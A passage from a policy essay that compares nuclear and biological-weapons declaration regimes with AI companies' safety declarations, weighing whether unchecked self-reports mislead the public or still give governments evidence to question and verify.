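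The usual reply is to start with a basic form and add checks later. Shoker and colleagues recommend voluntary measures partly because reluctant parties can join them more easily and the measures can grow into formal rules. Baker's nuclear study gives the best evidence that this can happen. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

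Nobody checks the BWC's declarations, almost forty years after they began. The nuclear and biological regimes each had a shock that might have led to reform. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the nuclear system. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons programme, but the BWC's members failed to agree on inspections. One likely reason for the difference is that the nuclear system already had an agency with inspectors and legal authority, so governments could extend its powers, while the BWC had no such agency. Superpower politics and the difficulty of inspecting biology also played a part, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

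Baker's advice for AI fits this reading. He recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The first declaration form can therefore be short, but somebody should have the right to ask questions about it and the duty to read the answers. A deadline for replies would be a small burden for an honest company. The fear of losing participants is also weaker under national law than it was in Geneva, because a company can't refuse a statute unless it gives up the market. That fear remains serious for voluntary schemes and for any agreement between states.

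### The case for no declarations

Some of the arguments above could lead to a more radical conclusion, that unchecked declarations are worse than none. They may reassure people who assume someone has verified them, and they take up the time of scarce safety staff. Governments can point to them as a reason to postpone real rules, and some BWC members suspected that work on the forms was causing this kind of delay. Turner and colleagues argue that under voluntary self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". If so, readers of the declarations learn mainly how the company wants to be seen.

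False comfort is a greater danger in AI than it was under the treaty, because few people read the treaty declarations. Journalists, investors and legislators follow what AI companies publish, and most of them can't judge a technical report.

The case for declarations is that governments would have less evidence without them. A report by Singer and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. Singer and colleagues support SB 53 because it requires companies, which hold most of the expertise, to produce evidence that officials can then check. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. METR could find weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about risk only because the company had written it down. Declarations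 also give prosecutors statements that they can pursue if the statements are false.

If declarations were abolished, companies would still describe their models as safe in advertisements and interviews, where they choose the subject and nobody can compare one answer with another. The Soviet government's one formal assurance before 1987 contained no specific details to question, while its first declaration at least gave American officials an address in Sverdlovsk to ask about.

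The case for abolishing declaration schemes is strongest where no one may ask questions and no one compares the answers. Even there, a plain warning would remove much of the harm with very little effort. Every unchecked scheme could print a disclaimer like the OECD's at the top of each company's report, where a hurried reader would see it.
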